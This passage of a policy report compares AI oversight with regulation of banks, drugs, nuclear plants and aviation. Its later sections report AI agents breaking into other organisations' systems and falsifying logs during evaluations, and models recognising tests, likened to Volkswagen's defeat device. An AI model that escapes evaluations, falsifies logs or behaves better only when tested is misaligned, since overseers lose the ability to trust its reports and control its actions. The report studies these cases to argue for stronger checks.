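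The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. Supervisors had found problems with its governance, its access to cash and its management of interest-rate risk. For about eight months in 2022 it had no chief risk officer. Its models had shown it intermittently breaching its limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022 managers changed the assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits in the bank, which lowered the measured risk without any change to the bank's bonds.

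The supervisors could have restricted the bank's growth or demanded faster repairs. They were preparing an enforcement agreement in 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed. In his review, Barr blamed slow procedures and a culture in which staff felt they needed more and more evidence before acting. He traced this partly to policy under his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who disputed that. Barr was reviewing his own institution, so some scepticism about where he put the blame is fair, but the count of open findings doesn't depend on his explanation.

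The bank's regulators probably never felt that the time was right to act, because the bank was profitable, its managers were cooperative, and each finding led to a plan for fixing the problem. A regulator of AI developers could easily face the same situation, with a long list of findings about monitoring and a company that promises to deal with them after the next release. One remedy is to set a deadline with a fixed consequence. If a serious finding were still open after 90 days, the company could not start a larger training run until the finding was closed or a named official publicly granted an extension.

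Credit Suisse, by contrast, had an active supervisor, but the bank still went from one scandal to the next. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, published its account of the case in December 2023, nine months after UBS took over the bank in an emergency. FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed correcting, 113 of them high or critical risks. It had also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals since 2012.

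FINMA concluded that it had reached the limits of its powers. It couldn't impose fines, could seldom publish its proceedings, and found it hard to hold individual managers responsible, so it asked for stronger powers in all three areas. A regulator has an obvious interest in saying it lacked powers after a bank it supervised has failed. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry in 2024 put the main blame on the bank's own leaders, but also criticised FINMA for granting Credit Suisse generous relief from capital rules in 2017. That relief, an exception in this report's sense, made the bank look stronger than it was.

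Both regulators had far better access than anyone has at an AI developer. They had dedicated staff, a legal right to documents and decades of practice. The attorneys general who enforce the new AI laws have none of this yet, so they are unlikely to act faster.

### Making a named person responsible

FINMA wanted something like Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which grew out of the inquiry into failures such as HBOS. The regime has applied to banks since March 2016. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can punish the manager, but only if it proves that the manager did not take the steps a reasonable person in that job would have taken. Parliament had originally required managers to prove that they had taken those steps, but dropped this requirement before the regime began.

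The statements address a problem seen throughout the Hugging Face incident, where outsiders still don't know who approved restarting the tests. Under such a regime, a developer would have had to name the person responsible for internal testing before anything went wrong, so it couldn't have attributed the decision to a committee afterwards.

The evidence that this improves behaviour is encouraging but weak. When the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. But firms have some reason to give their regulator a favourable answer. Nobody has compared similar banks with and without the regime, and British banks were changing in many other ways after the financial crisis.

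Penalties have been rare. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that raised concerns. Staley kept his job, but the fine is a useful precedent for protecting whistleblowers.

The case of Carlos Abarca is closer to a decision about releasing a model. He was chief information officer at TSB when the bank moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed, and many customers could not get into their accounts. Abarca had relied on assurances that the main supplier was ready, and the Prudential Regulation Authority found that he had not done enough to check them. It fined him £81,620 in April 2023. Regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million.

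The PRA only had to prove that a reasonable person in Abarca's position would have asked the supplier harder questions, not that the launch was a bad idea. People could apply the same standard to an AI developer even if they disagreed about how dangerous its models are. But the process took five years, and by then an AI model would be long obsolete.

Managers who fear punishment may also become defensive, as they may when a decision record names them. British firms have complained about paperwork and slow approvals, and in July 2025 the government proposed halving the regime's administrative burden. Some defensiveness about releases would be welcome at an AI developer, since delaying a model by a few weeks rarely hurts anyone badly. But it would be harmful if managers avoided asking for tests because they would have to deal with the results. A regulator can reduce this risk by treating a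 failure to check for problems as worse than a reasonable decision made after finding them.

Companies might also name someone without the power to do the job. A head of safety who can only advise could then take the blame for a release that the chief executive ordered. The British regime partly guards against this, because chief executives also need approval and have their own responsibilities. At OpenAI, the statement for releases should name the chief executive unless he has actually given someone else the power to block them.

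## Where comparisons with banks and other institutions break down

Much of the case for checking AI developers is an argument from analogy. Hidden decisions contributed to disasters at banks, companies and public agencies, and AI developers make similar decisions that are also hidden, so they need similar checks. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) makes a version of this argument and proposes an early-warning system for frontier AI modelled on the buffers and stress tests that regulators introduced in banking after 2008. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older mechanisms from a wider range of fields, including football referees and the quarantine of ships.

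The claim that developers have this kind of discretion is easy to accept, since OpenAI could decide for itself what its framework required of GPT-5.3-Codex. The rest of the argument is weaker, because secrecy may not have caused the older disasters and a check that works on a bank may not work on a developer.

An analogy can be useful even where it fails. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. It argues that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself an important lesson.

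### Was secrecy the cause?

If secrecy caused a failure, telling the right people in time should have prevented it. The table sorts five cases by who knew about the problem while they could still have acted.

| Who knew | Cases | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| **Almost nobody** | FTX's exemption for Alameda | An outsider with access to the code |
| **People inside, but not everyone who needed to know** | Challenger's waivers, the London Whale's limit breaches | A rule that sends repeated exceptions to someone more senior |
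| **Supervisors** | Silicon Valley Bank, Credit Suisse | A deadline for using powers they already had |

Secrecy explains the FTX case well, because few customers would have left their money there if they had known about Alameda. It explains part of the Challenger accident, since the Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that officials would have approved the launch if they had known all the facts. It is less clear whether secrecy explains the JPMorgan case, because the bank's regulator also received reports of the breaches.

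Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse are the main counterexamples to the argument for more disclosure to supervisors. Their supervisors already had the documents and had recorded the banks' faults, so more disclosure would have changed little.

Secrecy may have contributed even to Silicon Valley Bank's failure, because the Federal Reserve's supervisory findings were confidential. Depositors and legislators could not see how many problems the supervisors had found at the bank, so they could not ask why the supervisors had not acted on them. But publishing the findings might have made the bank fail sooner.

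Hidden discretion contributed to some of these failures, and others happened because people who could see the problem did not act. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, as with Challenger, some of the staff knew about the problem and their leaders did not, so better disclosure might have helped. It would help less at a developer whose directors already knew about a danger and kept putting off a decision.

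### Counting only the disasters

Investigators write long reports about disasters and almost nothing about exceptions that ended harmlessly. Suppose that five of 100 companies fail, and that investigators find hidden exceptions at all five. If only 19 of the 95 survivors also had hidden exceptions, then 5 of the 24 companies with them failed, compared with none of the other 76. That would be strong evidence that hidden exceptions are dangerous. If all 95 survivors had them, the exceptions would not explain why those five companies failed and the others didn't, but the five accident reports would read the same.

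Looking only at failures can also hide a danger. The night before Challenger's last flight, engineers argued about whether cold weather damaged the shuttle's seals. They looked only at earlier flights with damaged seals, and saw damage in both warm and cool weather. The Rogers Commission later added the flights without damage and found that seals had been damaged on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or warmer, but on all four at 63°F or colder.

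Hatz also points out that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and that scholars of early nuclear policy have only one case to study. Some of the evidence for checks avoids these problems. Ellul and Yerramilli compared banks that did badly with banks that did well, and the Gujarat researchers assigned auditing rules at random, so their results deserve more weight than another account of Enron. An AI developer could also help by recording in its register what happened after each exception, even when nothing went wrong.

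### Aducanumab: an override in full view

The American approval of the drug aducanumab in 2021 shows what happens when an agency overrides its advisers in public. Aducanumab clears clumps of protein called amyloid plaques from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an independent committee's analysis suggested they would fail. Biogen later reexamined the data and argued that the drug worked, although patients given it had declined more slowly in only one of the trials.

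On 6 November 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) presented this evidence to 11 outside advisers at a public meeting. None recommended approval; ten voted no and one was uncertain, according to House Energy and Commerce Democrats. The FDA also has a faster route, called accelerated approval, for drugs that improve a stand-in measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Alzforum reports that FDA officials told the advisers this route was not under consideration. On 7 June 2021 the FDA used it to approve the drug, because the drug reduced plaques.

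Patrizia Cavazzoni, the head of the FDA's drug centre, explained the approval the same day in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*. She conceded that the data left "residual uncertainties regarding clinical benefit", that the advisers had disagreed, and that they had not discussed accelerated approval. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, called her statement an unusual step. The statement contains much of what a good decision record would, and few AI developers have published anything as frank about a release.

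Other people could act on the disagreement because they knew about it. Three advisers resigned in protest, and several big hospitals refused to offer the drug. A month after the approval, the FDA narrowed the drug's label from everyone with Alzheimer's to people in the early stages. In April 2022 Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, restricted coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen had estimated that sales could reach $18 billion a year, but aducanumab brought in $3 million in 2021 and later left the market.

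Axios' *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval* (2022) describes Medicare's coverage limits as effectively dooming the drug commercially. But sales were tiny even before Medicare's decision, and the doubts of doctors and private insurers had probably done much to hold them down.

The openness did not stop the approval, and the public saw much less than it seemed to. Congressional investigators needed 18 months and more than 500,000 pages of documents to establish how the FDA had reached its decision. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) recounts that FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year. Nobody had formally recorded 66 of the calls and exchanges. The briefing document that the FDA and Biogen wrote together for the advisers did not adequately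 represent the doubts of the FDA's own statisticians. An internal FDA review criticised the joint document eight days before the approval, but the FDA did not publish the review.

The health department's inspector general sampled 24 accelerated approvals and found concerns in three, including aducanumab (HHS OIG, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*). It recommended that the FDA define when an internal council must advise on an application. The FDA disagreed and had not adopted the recommendation when the inspector general closed it in May 2026.

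*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 advisory meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA rarely overrode its advisers quickly, approving only eight of 66 new drugs within a year of a negative vote. By late 2022 it had approved a third of those whose negative vote still stood, but often years later, when there may have been new evidence. The number of meetings also fell, from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a research review, suggests that the FDA avoids going back to its advisers before a controversial reversal. Cost and the pandemic are other possible reasons for the decline. An AI developer that had to publish every override might likewise ask its advisers fewer questions, so it should also publish which decisions they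 never saw.

AI also lacks a good counterpart to Medicare. Hospitals and insurers had reason to refuse a doubtful drug because they would be paying for it and their own patients would be taking it. A company that buys access to a powerful model gets the benefit while much of the danger falls on strangers, so it might buy the model even after reading a frank account of an override.

### What makes AI harder to check

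Banks measure risk in money, so a board can add up the possible losses across the bank, set a limit and see when a trader exceeds it. Nobody has an equivalent unit for AI. A refusal rate, a score on a hacking test and a week of unmonitored work can't be added together. This makes limits and totals less useful to an AI developer's directors, who can count exceptions but can't tell how much of the agreed risk the company has already taken. A common unit lets someone else repeat the calculation, though it doesn't guarantee honesty, as JPMorgan's risk model showed.

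Banks also have long records of which loans went bad. Frontier models have existed for only a few years, and although they have caused no known catastrophe on the scale that developers' frameworks describe, that record is too short to show that the risk is low. If every release carried the same independent risk, 50 releases without a catastrophe would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk of almost 6% per release. The short record weakens insurance and stress tests, which depend on past losses. It also makes it harder to judge whether someone who approved a release acted reasonably.

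A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with detailed written standards, and investors know what a "qualified opinion" means. AI evaluators have few such standards. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a clinical trial's endpoint or an aircraft's airworthiness. Two competent outsiders could therefore examine the same safeguards and reach opposite conclusions. The lack of standards weakens judgments about safety more than reviews of compliance, because an auditor can still check whether a test took place and who saw the result.

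The speed of change weakens any check that follows a fixed schedule. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish, for each new generation of models, how long it takes to get from the start of training to a model that is ready for release, and how long an independent team takes to complete a review that it defined beforehand. They admit that there is no natural ratio between the two durations and that companies will try to manipulate both. Their more useful idea is "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next model before anyone has resolved the serious questions about the last one. A company can limit the debt by publishing in advance what it must finish before the next step.

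OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic version of GPT-4o in about a day because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights, or has them stolen, can't withdraw the model, so checks after release lose much of their value. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that nuclear weapons require rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas copies of a model spread cheaply. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that with public weights, there is also no company in which to place a supervisor. Review therefore has to happen before publication and consider how people could change the model by training it further.

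Competition across borders weakens orders to stop, because a country that halts its own developers does not halt anyone else's. Officials will hear this objection whenever they consider such an order. Banks also compete across borders, but supervisors from 28 jurisdictions agree on common standards through the Basel Committee, and each applies them at home. The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other much less, yet in 1987 they agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Some of the researchers in Hatz's review think governments could verify an AI agreement by tracking advanced chips, which are physical and come from few suppliers. Chips are still harder to detect than radioactive material, and counting them would not show what anyone was training.

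A bank needs a licence, which its supervisor can revoke. Supervisors almost never do this, but the possibility gives their letters and warnings more force. American AI developers need no comparable safety licence, so ignoring a regulator's warning can lead to just a fine, which a large company can easily afford. Amodei's proposal to let regulators block dangerous models would give them much of the power they lack. But the power to revoke Credit Suisse's licence didn't prevent the bank's scandals, and its supervisor never used it.

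The last difference, which has few parallels in banking, is that a model may be able to tell when it is being tested and behave better than usual. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish tests from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, but its good results are less reassuring, which weakens every check that relies on tests before release.

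The closest precedent is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust only during it. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the difference in 2014 by measuring emissions while driving the cars. AI evaluators should likewise compare test results with records of ordinary use. The analogy is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception deliberately, and investigators could eventually find it in the code. An AI model could deceive evaluators without anyone programming it to, and they may not be able to find the deception by reading the weights.

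### Secrecy protects different things

Bank supervisors have an unusually good reason to keep information confidential. A bank lends out most of its customers' money, so even a sound bank can fail if everyone asks for their money at once. In September 2007 the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked for emergency support, and by the next morning customers were queuing to withdraw their savings. The run on Silicon Valley Bank followed the bank's announcement of a large loss on bonds.

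Even a vague rumour of weakness can start a run that brings down a bank. If alarming news drives customers away from an AI model, the developer loses revenue but the model doesn't become more dangerous. The developer's better reason for secrecy is that attackers could exploit what it discloses, but they generally need details to do so. A developer can therefore disclose that it overrode its advisers, name who made the decision, and report how many monitors were off, even in cases where a bank supervisor would have to stay silent.

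Disclosure can sometimes be risky even if the developer publishes no details. News that a model is extraordinarily good at hacking, for example, might encourage a foreign government to steal it. The need for secrecy can also end sooner than it does for a bank. A flaw in a safeguard becomes much less sensitive once the developer has repaired it, while a bank may remain fragile for years.

### What makes AI easier to check

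Very few companies develop frontier AI. METR found twelve companies with safety frameworks in 2025, whereas the United States has more than 4,000 banks. A small team of officials could know every important developer well, though it might also become too friendly with them.

A public release gives outsiders a definite date by which the evidence, objections and approval must exist. A bank takes on risk through thousands of small transactions every day, and it is often hard to say when anyone decided to accept the total. The advantage over banks is smaller for internal deployment, where use can spread gradually from one team to the next.

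Computers also record far more than people do. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. No bank could search every conversation its traders had ever had. But a search can only find what was logged, and OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their logs.

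An investigator can also rerun the same model in the same situation as many times as needed, changing one detail at a time, which is impossible with a crashed aircraft or a failed bank. Developers should therefore keep a copy of every model they deploy, including those used only by staff, along with the instructions and tools it had at the time. Being able to rerun a model is a great advantage even though some models recognise tests, but outside evaluators can do so only if the developer grants access.

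### Better models than banking

Another industry may be a better model where banking fits badly. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a disagreement about how far AI developers can borrow safety practices from other industries. Some people would transfer existing safety controls to AI with minor changes. Others have found that hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices reveal problems in AI systems but need to be combined with continuous monitoring. A third group would choose a different industry's tools for each kind of harm. Kierans and colleagues lean towards this view, which seems the most sensible because the differences above each affect different checks. *Beyond Training* (2026) also concludes that finance, drugs and aviation offer partial lessons but no complete template.

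Nuclear power is a better guide than banking to decisions that could cause a rare catastrophe. British nuclear operators have to write a safety case, as OpenAI now hopes to do for its training runs. Because the operator has to show that the plant is safe, the regulator can withhold permission for the next stage without proving that it is dangerous. Applied to AI, this would make an unanswered safety question a reason to wait. Kierans and colleagues write that American nuclear operators can also be liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate. The same rule would suit an AI developer whose model weights were stolen.

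Nuclear engineers can build much of a safety case from known physics and the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody can list the parts of a neural network and say how often each one fails. A safety case can also end up justifying what people already believe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. Kierans and colleagues cite research on the Fukushima disaster that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. An AI safety case therefore needs a reviewer whose job is to argue against it.

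Aviation offers the best model for learning from incidents. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. By 1976 the United States had a confidential reporting system. NASA ran it because pilots did not want to confess to the aviation regulator, which could punish them. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

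AI developers have much the same problem the airlines had. Anthropic searched its transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and a shared system for reporting near misses could have prompted that search earlier. The system would need a list of reportable events, agreed in advance, so that companies could not decide case by case that an escape was too minor to mention. But aviation is a flawed model because, as *Beyond Training* observes, it accepts some failures and learns from each one. This is reasonable when the worst accident destroys one aircraft, but not when a single failure could do irreversible damage on a much larger scale. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are also a reason to be cautious about copying how new aircraft are certified.

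Drug approval is a closer comparison than banking for the decision to release a model. A single agency can reject a specific product on a specific date, and the company must define success before it sees the results. However, developers frequently update their models after release, whereas an approved drug stays the same. An AI model can also cause harm during testing, for example by breaking into another company's systems, while a drug in a laboratory poses little risk to the public. Requiring approval only before sale would therefore come too late for some of the worst risks.

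For Biogen's drug aducanumab, the FDA accepted a reduction in plaques as a substitute for evidence that patients would benefit. AI developers similarly rely on refusal rates and test scores as substitutes for evidence that a model will do little harm in the world. Biogen had a legal duty to test whether the reduction in plaques predicted a benefit to patients, although the FDA gave it until August 2029 to finish the trial. A developer that releases a model based on a 91.5% refusal rate has no comparable duty to test whether that rate predicts how much harm the model will do.
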